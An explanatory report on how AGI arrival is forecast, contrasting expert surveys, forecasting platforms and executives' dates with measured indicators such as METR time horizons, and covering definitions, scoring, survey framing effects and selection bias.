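# Forecasting AGI: expert dates versus measured progress

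## What is being forecast, and what counts as a measurement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Governments, companies and investors want to know how near it is, since laws and school curricula take years to change. The two main ways to forecast its arrival are to ask informed people for a date and to track how fast quantities that anyone can measure today are rising, such as test scores, the length of task an AI can finish, or the computing power used to build it.

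R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* collects several widely differing answers from 2026. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, put himself at "70 to 80% there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thought AGI had already arrived, but by AGI he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He gave a hundred thousand such agents no chance of building another Nvidia. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks it is a mistake to assume AGI is close. The three men disagree partly about what the machines can do, but much of the difference comes from what they mean by AGI.

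### A target that moves

The term AGI has never had one meaning. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, traces an early definition to 1997. That definition was written in the context of international security and covered systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The working definition above is close to OpenAI's and follows Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They admit that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how much is "most". An AI that could do every desk job but no plumbing might or might not qualify, depending on how those questions are answered.

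Surveys of researchers have used a higher bar. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which the same would hold for every occupation. The combined forecasts put the two about seventy years apart, even though they look like nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which rules out economic deployment as a requirement. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless describe full automation as requiring it, and Grace and colleagues think some of their own respondents may have read the question that way too.

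"Transformative AI" is a different sort of target because it is defined by its consequences. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, explains that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used the term for AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. No laboratory test could establish that an AI had done this. A system well short of AGI might meet the definition, and building AGI would not be enough to meet it if the makers kept the system confined.

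Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has one of the strictest definitions of AGI. He requires it to have every cognitive capability that people have, including the kind that produced general relativity. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares two of his forecasts. In January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away, and a few months later he put it at about 2030, give or take a year. Unless both forecasts use the same definition, a listener cannot tell whether he changed his mind about the technology or relaxed his definition.

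Forecasts can use the same term for different things. An older survey used "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. The forecasting website Metaculus uses its own four-part definition. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls that definition too strict because it includes general robotic skills, and too loose because it leaves out carrying out long projects. An AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote office jobs.

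A more basic objection is that "human-level" has no fixed meaning. People's abilities vary enormously, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no agreed list of tasks, or agreed way of combining abilities, for comparing a machine with "a human". One reply is to choose a standard, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues do in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They use a well-educated adult, take ten areas of ability from a leading psychological theory of intelligence, and adapt human tests to score AI systems on each. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

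This does not refute the objection, since another team could choose other areas and get other numbers. But a forecast needs only a threshold that people on both sides will agree an AI has crossed, not a theory of intelligence. A poverty line is also a convention, and economists can still count who falls below it. Forecasts suffer real damage when no threshold is set, and the field is bad at setting one. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some current models are already a kind of AGI because the company's model Claude codes about as well as its top engineers.

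### Existence, use and effects

Even if everyone agreed on the definition, two forecasters could still be predicting different events, because an ability can exist for years before it matters to most people. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when firms and the public use it in ordinary products and workflows. Societal transformation starts when productivity, jobs or national security measurably change.

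In one example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both can be right, without disagreeing about the technology at all. A laboratory might build the system in 2029, then spend some years on safety checks and legal trouble before selling it widely, and employers might take another decade to reorganise work around it.

It is unclear how long the gaps last. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months because software needs no new wiring, and a capable enough AI might help with its own roll-out. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than redesigning a factory, so ChatGPT's growth is better evidence of how quickly people can get access to AI than of how quickly AI affects the economy.

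Which stage to watch depends on the decision. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if only a few people have access to it. A ministry planning to retrain clerks can wait for signs in the labour market, which will probably give it some warning.

### Dates and indicators

A timeline is a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for the arrival of AGI or a similar milestone. An expert date is a timeline based on one person's judgement or several people's combined, rather than on a stated calculation. An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly by a stated procedure and treated as a sign of AI progress.

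An indicator needs a procedure that other people can repeat, as well as a number. The 57% in *A Definition of AGI* comes with such a procedure, but Brockman's "70 to 80%" is a judgement. It may be a very good one, given what he can see inside OpenAI, but nobody else can check it.

Indicators fall into three groups, according to where in the process they sit:

- **Inputs** are what developers put in, chiefly computing power and money. A 2024 analysis from the research group Epoch AI, which Sarma and colleagues cite, put the growth in computing power for training leading models at four to five times a year. Inputs are comparatively easy to count, where companies disclose them, but the same amount of computing can produce a better or a worse model.
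- **Performance** is what the systems can do under test. It includes scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In December 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours, at 50% success, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since gone far beyond that.
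- **Effects** are what happens outside the laboratory: adoption, revenue, productivity. ChatGPT's first 100 million users are an example. Effects are the closest of the three to what most people care about, and they tend to come last.

Dates and indicators are the ends of a range. Indicators involve judgement, because people decide which tasks go into a benchmark and what score would count as AGI. Forecasters, in turn, follow measured progress, and forecasts on prediction platforms often move quickly after a major model release. In the middle of the range are calculations such as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" model, which projects when enough computing power will be available to match estimates of what the brain does. The model uses measured growth in computing power, but the choice of the brain as the yardstick is a judgement, and the resulting date depends heavily on it. Grace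 and colleagues, who run the largest survey of AI researchers, do not treat its answers as a reliable guide on their own. They list trend extrapolation (projecting a measured rate of change into the future) among the other noisy methods to combine with them.

### The word "prophecy"

Some critics call expert dates prophecies, a word that also has a neutral technical sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, Popper distinguished a conditional prediction, "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from an unconditional prophecy, "Y will take place". Natural science mostly makes conditional predictions. It can sometimes prophesy, as with an eclipse, when it has a law that if X, then Y, and grounds for saying that X holds.

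Many expert dates are conditional forecasts rather than prophecies, which have no conditions attached. Grace and colleagues, for example, told researchers answering their question on high-level machine intelligence to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A forecast based on measurements can still be a prophecy if it leaves out its condition. A chart can support the statement "if this rate continues, the line reaches that level in 2029", but not the date on its own.

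Critics usually mean "prophecy" as an insult. Véliz, in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, a summary of her 2026 book *Prophecy*, argues that predictions are often "power plays in disguise" and that technology executives who talk about the future are doing marketing. She also says that forecasts about society, unlike forecasts of rain, can be self-fulfilling. Warburton, in *When tech bros predict the future, boo loudly*, a sympathetic column, says that Véliz uses the word disparagingly. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, applies it to the claim that AGI is five to twenty years off. He argues that this is soon enough to justify huge investment but distant enough to postpone accountability. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) likewise connects shifting AGI dates with funding cycles and competition.

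These claims are mostly about why people announce dates, and all of them could be true of a date that turned out to be correct. An executive with shares to sell may also know more about the company's next model than anyone outside it. O'Sullivan's window fits recent years poorly, since the Metaculus median was about fifty years away in 2020 and had moved to 2033 by February 2026. The self-fulfilling part of the argument is stronger, but it also applies to published indicators, because a steep chart can attract investors just as a chief executive's date can. This report uses "expert date" for these statements because the term doesn't imply that they are sales talk.

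### Scoring a forecast

People usually judge whether to trust a forecaster by comparing the forecaster's stated probabilities with what happened. Calibration is the match between the two. If someone gives each of many events a 10% chance and about a tenth of them occur, that person is well calibrated at 10%.

The Brier score of a single forecast is (p − o)², the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

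| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Over many forecasts, a forecaster gets the best average score by giving honest probabilities. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p will average (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. For events that happen one time in ten, a forecast of 10% averages 0.09 and a forecast of 50% averages 0.25.

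This doesn't work with only one event. Suppose a careful forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a second person guesses 50%, and then it arrives. The careful forecaster gets the worse score, 0.81 against 0.25. But events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% happen one time in ten, and this may have been one of them, so the result can't distinguish bad judgement from bad luck. Ten events wouldn't help much. A forecaster whose 10% is accurate will see none of the ten happen about 35% of the time, and one whose "10%" events really occur 20% of the time will still see none about 11% of the time. With a hundred events, the first forecaster should see roughly ten happen and the second roughly twenty, a difference that luck seldom hides.

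AGI will arrive at most once, so asking about each year separately ("by the end of 2027?", "by the end of 2028?") produces more scores but hardly any more evidence. Scoring also requires deciding whether AGI has arrived, and that depends on the definition. It already has by Huang's, but by Hassabis's it plainly had not in January 2026. Sarma and colleagues therefore count the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, since even researchers who know AI very well have no track record of predicting AGI. Forecasts about indicators are easier to check. Someone who predicts next year's longest time horizon will find out next year whether they were right, and can then try again.

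## The case for asking experts for a date

Nobody can check an expert's date for AGI until AGI arrives, but many people have to make plans that depend on such a date before then. A student who starts medical school in 2026 will qualify in the 2030s. A parliament that passes a law on AI has to decide when to review it, and a finance ministry borrowing for thirty years has to assume something about future wages. Each choice involves a guess about when machines will be able to do most human work, even if nobody mentions it.

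Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts and its surveys of AI researchers, thinks guesses about AI's future are unavoidable. She argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys that governments are betting on the size of a technology's benefits and harms whether they rush it or regulate it carefully. She would prefer to use a trustworthy quantitative model where one exists. Otherwise, she would rather have the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

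A rough guess is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £10 million, and would save £100 million if AGI arrived by 2035 and nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth the money if the chance of AGI by 2035 is above 10%. If one expert puts that chance at 20% and another at 60%, both estimates justify the scheme.

Experts can also forecast events for which no test exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20%. Superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, gave it 8%, but their estimate rose to 18% assuming that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. No benchmark could have produced these estimates, because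 the event has never happened. The estimates might be wrong, but they give planners something to watch for.

### What insiders know

Experts at AI companies see results months before anyone publishes them. They know which experiments failed, and which promising methods keep failing for reasons nobody has written up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions some obstacles that evidence on AI-assisted research tends to leave out, such as ambiguous goals and the long time it can take to learn whether a change to an algorithm helped. Someone who has worked on these problems for years should have a better sense of how much they slow progress than someone reading a chart of test scores.

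Some evidence suggests that expert knowledge improves forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who took a leader's promise of six months to mean six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

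Insiders have an advantage in short-range forecasts. A company with an unreleased model knows a good deal about what its customers will be able to buy next spring. For more distant dates, such as 2035, its staff have to rely on the same sort of reasoning as everyone else, though perhaps with better intuitions.

Researchers inside and outside AI companies also reach different conclusions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may have seen things the academics hadn't, or people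 who expect explosive growth may join AI companies. The interviews can't show which explanation is right. Even the participants who accepted that AI might improve itself disagreed on timelines.

### Why ask so many people

The main statistical argument for surveys is that averaging many forecasts can reduce error, even when each expert is unreliable. Suppose that each forecaster's error has a typical size of s years (its standard deviation), and that the errors are independent. The average of n forecasts then has a typical error of s/√n. If s is 20 years, averaging a hundred forecasts reduces the typical error to 2 years.

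Averaging forecasts helps less when the forecasters' errors are correlated. If each of n forecasters has a typical error of s, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With s at 20 years and ρ at only 0.25, a hundred forecasters get the error down to about 10 years, and a million more would barely improve on that. AI researchers read the same papers and all saw ChatGPT in the same few months, and averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the mistakes they share as a result.

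### How a questionnaire becomes a year

For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found working email addresses for 18,459 of them and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. A pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate, so they offered everyone $50. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would have no special reason to accept.

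They then assigned questions at random. On the date of human-level performance, 1,714 respondents answered about high-level machine intelligence (every task) and 774 about full automation of labour (every occupation). The occupations group first had to estimate when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category for that last job was computing and mathematical work, which is roughly what the respondents do. They may understand its difficulties better than outsiders do, or people may tend to see their own job as hard.

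Each question came in two versions, again assigned at random. In the fixed-probability version, people gave the number of years until they would put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they were given the years and gave the probabilities. AI Impacts (2022) used the same format in its earlier questionnaire, where people answering about full automation of labour gave the chance of it within 10, 20 and 50 years. The question about tasks uses 40 years instead of 50 because of an old mistake, which the team kept to make the rounds comparable.

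Either way, a respondent supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers then fit a curve called a gamma distribution to these points to get a complete forecast. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that some curves fit badly. One respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% on the fitted curve. He also tried more flexible curves that fit every point exactly, but they made little difference to the forecast for the group as a whole.

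How the curves are combined matters more. AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year, and headlines report the year in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%, and neither is obviously the right summary of a group that disagrees so much. Adamczewski used the median, though he had very little confidence that it was an improvement, and merged the questions on tasks and occupations. He got a 50% date of 2073. From the same questionnaires, Grace and colleagues had got 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

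He also shows that a single year hides wide disagreement among the experts. In his merged results, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of anywhere from 1% to 60%. For occupations alone, answers about 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so few were close to the average. The respondents don't seem to have realised how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date for all tasks, only 10% answered "a lot".

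### Platforms and markets

Surveys are slow, and respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Forecasting platforms try to fix both problems. On Metaculus, people enter forecasts and revise them when news arrives, the site combines them into a community forecast, and a scoring rule rewards accurate forecasters. Its AGI question has received nearly 2,000 forecasts. Sarma and colleagues say the site has strong calibration on well-specified short-term questions and reacts faster than an annual survey can.

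In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance of the event. Anyone who thinks the chance is 50% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. People therefore have a reason to trade on good information, and those who are confident but poorly informed tend to lose money.

Both methods need resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. These rules ensure that everyone forecasts the same event, which is rarely true of public statements about AGI. They also change what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues think that concrete criteria are usually narrower than what people mean by AGI and therefore easier to meet, which would make these forecasts too early. Metaculus's robotics requirement could instead make its forecasts too late.

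For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists in April and May 2026 whether more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a majority before 2100 and, if it occurred, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

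It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and even odds don't come until the late 2050s. (This is rough, because medians across a group don't combine exactly.)

Long waits are a particular problem for markets. At 4% interest, 39 cents put in a bank in 2026 would grow to $1 by 2050, so even a trader who was certain of winning wouldn't pay more than 39 cents in 2026 for a contract that pays $1 in 2050. A reader who took the price for a probability would mistake the trader's certainty for a 39% chance. Few people want to lock up money for that long, and in a market with few traders one rich participant can move the price. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with a stake in AI companies might want to do that. Metaculus doesn't tie up anyone's money,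 but its users also have to wait for their scores, and someone who wants a good reputation next year has little reason to spend a week thinking about 2050.

### How the dates have moved

All the AI Impacts surveys used nearly the same wording, so their results are comparable. The dates are when the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
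|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave the 2016 figure for occupations as 122 years away. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first reported the 2022 date for tasks as 2059, and later data cleaning moved it by a year.

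The experts' date for tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, despite GPT-3 and many other advances. It then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included ChatGPT's launch. The 2022 respondents also expected that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it was doing so by 2024 at the latest.

AI Impacts released the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were by then more than 18 months old, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes. The newest large survey of AI researchers therefore records what they thought before most of the models now in use existed.

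Metaculus's forecasts are more up to date. In February 2026, its forecasters gave a median date of 2033 for AGI and a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, according to 80,000 Hours. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before, although the median was still much earlier than in 2020.

### Two questions, sixty-nine years apart

The 2023 gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is the biggest problem for anyone using these forecasts, since the two questions describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions rather than from differences between the respondents.

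The researchers offer several possible causes for the gap between the answers on tasks and occupations. Only the question on tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Only the question on occupations made them think through particular jobs first, and it is easier to imagine AI taking over "every task" than replacing a surgeon. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, staying human, although the question told them to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage.

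Any of these might explain part of the gap, but none shows which date to believe. Adamczewski found that the earlier date, for tasks, had been reported far more widely than the date for occupations.

Forecasts shouldn't depend on whether respondents are given fixed years and asked for probabilities or given fixed probabilities and asked for years, since both versions ask about the same event. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing within one definition at ten to fifteen years. The effect was slightly larger for the 2023 question on tasks, where the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years among people who gave years and after 34 among people who gave probabilities.

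The raw answers on occupations are even stranger. The median respondent gave a date 70 years away when asked for the year with an even chance, but gave only a 10% chance when asked about the next 50 years. One person could hold both views only by expecting the chance to jump from 10% to 50% in the two decades after 2073. More likely, most people have no forecast until someone asks for one, and they then build it from the details in the question.

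Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. They accept that such effects count against treating any of the answers as an accurate guide. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. AI researchers' estimates probably vary less, since they routinely work with numbers.

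### Who chooses to answer

Early surveys had a selection problem. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2025) found that respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. But 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that this group was also the most eager to reply. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that the choice of conference had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. Those at the conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and were more certain about it.

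People who choose to spend their careers on a technology tend to be optimistic about it. AI Impacts guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that using a group selected for optimism could make the median date around two decades earlier, and that using public statements instead of surveys could make it up to another decade earlier. A 2025 forecasting exercise on AI fits this pattern. Its volunteers had a median of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is twelve years before the date in the December 2024 survey, though some of the difference is because the exercise counted only cognitive tasks.

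AI Impacts avoids the worst of this by inviting everyone who had published at certain venues, though most of them don't reply. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened the survey. AI Impacts answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of very advanced AI also gave the same median chance of human extinction as everyone else, 5%.

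These are good answers to an objection about extinction, but for dates the known biases may well run the opposite way. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to master every task eleven years sooner than the others did, and they were less likely to take part. The response rate fell to 10% in the December 2024 survey. Portfolio reports the team's view that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. These researchers have the private knowledge that made experts worth asking. A full response might give an earlier date than 2042, but nobody knows by how much.

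Small polls don't help settle when AGI will arrive. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, so each percentage point represents about one person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Yet 52.4% thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

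### Agreement on direction

Defenders of expert dates reply that the wording of the question and who responds may affect the dates, but not the direction in which they move. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. Both versions of the question on tasks gave earlier dates in 2023 than the combined forecast of 2022. Metaculus forecasts also moved earlier over several years, as did those from models based on computing power. Sarma and colleagues think this consistency across methods strengthens the signal, but warn that every method has serious limitations.

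The reply holds if the effect of wording is constant. If a certain wording always makes people answer thirty years too late, the error is in both surveys, and subtracting one from the other removes it. But the effect has varied. The gap between the dates given for tasks and for occupations went from 77 years to 104, then 69, then 56, so the subtraction shows the direction of the change much more reliably than its size.

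The methods are also less independent than they look. Metaculus users can read the surveys, surveyed researchers can look at Metaculus, and both groups watched the same chatbots appear. When their forecasts move together, it shows that something impressed them. That something may have been good evidence, and in 2023 it probably was, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the forecasts were independent.

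The agreement has already failed once. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the Metaculus dates moved two years later, although by Todd's account AI was progressing faster than nearly everyone had expected. The shift is small compared with the earlier fall, and it may reflect the robotics in the site's criteria more than a changed view of AI. Still, someone relying only on the direction of the dates that year would have concluded that AGI was getting further away.

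A ministry can reasonably treat the long-run shift in expert dates as a reason to bring forward its review of AI policy. The shift doesn't show which decade to plan for, because a bias shared by two dates cancels out of the difference between them but remains in each date. In the newest AI Impacts survey, the forecast is 2042 when the question is about tasks and 2098 when it is about jobs.

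## The case for measuring progress instead

Some people distrust expert dates for AGI because they can shift by decades with the wording of the question, and prefer to measure what AI can do now and how fast that is changing. These measurements don't produce a date for AGI by themselves, but they give planners evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about the 2040s.

Other people can repeat a measurement or rerun its analysis with one assumption changed, which nobody can do with Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in about 2030. METR publishes data behind its time horizons, and outsiders have used it to look for mistakes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, objected that METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, although few people succeeded at some tasks and nobody succeeded at others. Allowing for this uncertainty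 changed METR's estimate of how quickly horizons double by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and taking people's failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias, that stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data.

Mistakes in forecasts of measured progress also show up within months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to slightly under 20 hours. She guessed 24 in case the trend had sped up. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast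 was much too low.

Cotra's forecast may have been good after all. METR's figure for the best public models in November was 27 hours, though it came from a new and harder set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the forecast. Either way, Cotra had evidence for reassessing the forecast after seven weeks.

People can also agree on a measurement without agreeing on what AGI is. Jensen Huang thinks AGI has arrived and Gary Marcus thinks it isn't close, but both could run the same tests on the same model and get roughly the same score. They would still disagree about how much those tests matter, and to settle that they would need some idea of what AGI has to be able to do.

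### Opinion swings and a steady index

Measurements also don't change with the mood of the people watching. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin describes making a video about why experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. Expert opinion reversed just as he finished the research.

In October 2025, many people considered GPT-5 a flop, although its abilities matched the existing trend. The well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought they would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying some newer agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Tens of thousands of others reacted similarly to Claude Opus 4.5.

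According to Wiblin, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one score for each model, rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. It then rose two to three times faster from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, until at least July 2026. Other analyses of the data find a smaller acceleration, but all of them show AI improving at least as fast in late 2025 as it ever had, so the index alone gave no reason to become more pessimistic in October 2025.

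That person would also have missed that a small, steady improvement can turn a useless agent into a useful one within a few months, without any jump in an index. Wiblin thinks people were excited because the models had finally become reliable enough on each step to be worth trusting with a whole project. Suppose a project has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of such projects. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.5% it finishes 61%.

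Karpathy changed his mind partly because what agents were good for had really changed. His mistake was the earlier prediction of a decade, which he made while the measured trend showed no sign of slowing. An index can correct such a mistake, but people who use the tools may be the first to notice when agents cross a threshold.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An ordinary benchmark score is hard to interpret because a model that gets 60% might be brilliant or mediocre, depending on the questions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposes using human working time as the scale instead, because most people have some idea of what an engineer can do in an hour.

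METR starts with a collection of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses a version with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories). Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer that marks the result as a success or a failure.

METR then times software engineers on the tasks, typically recording about four attempts at each one. It averages the times of the successful attempts using a geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For times of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about two and a half hours, while the ordinary mean is more than three and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

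An AI gets the same instructions and works alone. METR runs it several times on each task, since a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. How long the AI takes doesn't matter.

From all these successes and failures, METR estimates how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the formula is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

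The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when the chance of success is 50%. The number α is higher for a more capable AI. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the left-hand side by β, so a larger β means the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. A computer finds the α and β that best fit the results. The chance of success, plotted against the logarithm of human time, forms an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve.

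To find the time horizon, METR reads off the point where p is 50%. The left-hand side is then zero, so log₂ t = α/β, and the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β, in minutes. Take an imaginary AI with an α of 3.6 and a β of 0.6:

| Time the task takes a person | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 8% |

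Since 3.6/0.6 is 6, the 50% time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. At 80% success, it is about 13 minutes. If the next model has an α of 4.2 and the same β, its 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and each further increase of 0.6 in α doubles it again. Steady gains in α therefore produce exponential growth in the time horizon. METR doesn't assume this growth, because the calculation doesn't use the models' release dates.

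A time horizon of 64 minutes means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 64 minutes. It doesn't measure how long the AI works. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. METR chose 50% mainly because its estimates are most precise around that success rate. An employer who needs an AI to succeed nearly every time on tasks of a given length would have to wait for the 50% horizon to double several more times.

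### How fast time horizons are growing

In March 2025, METR reported in its first results that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and at the old rate it would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026.

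The latest value is less reliable than the growth rate, partly because it is hard to find people to time on very long tasks. In January 2026 METR had human measurements for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By the summer the best models had roughly reached the top of the scale, and METR had to write longer tasks.

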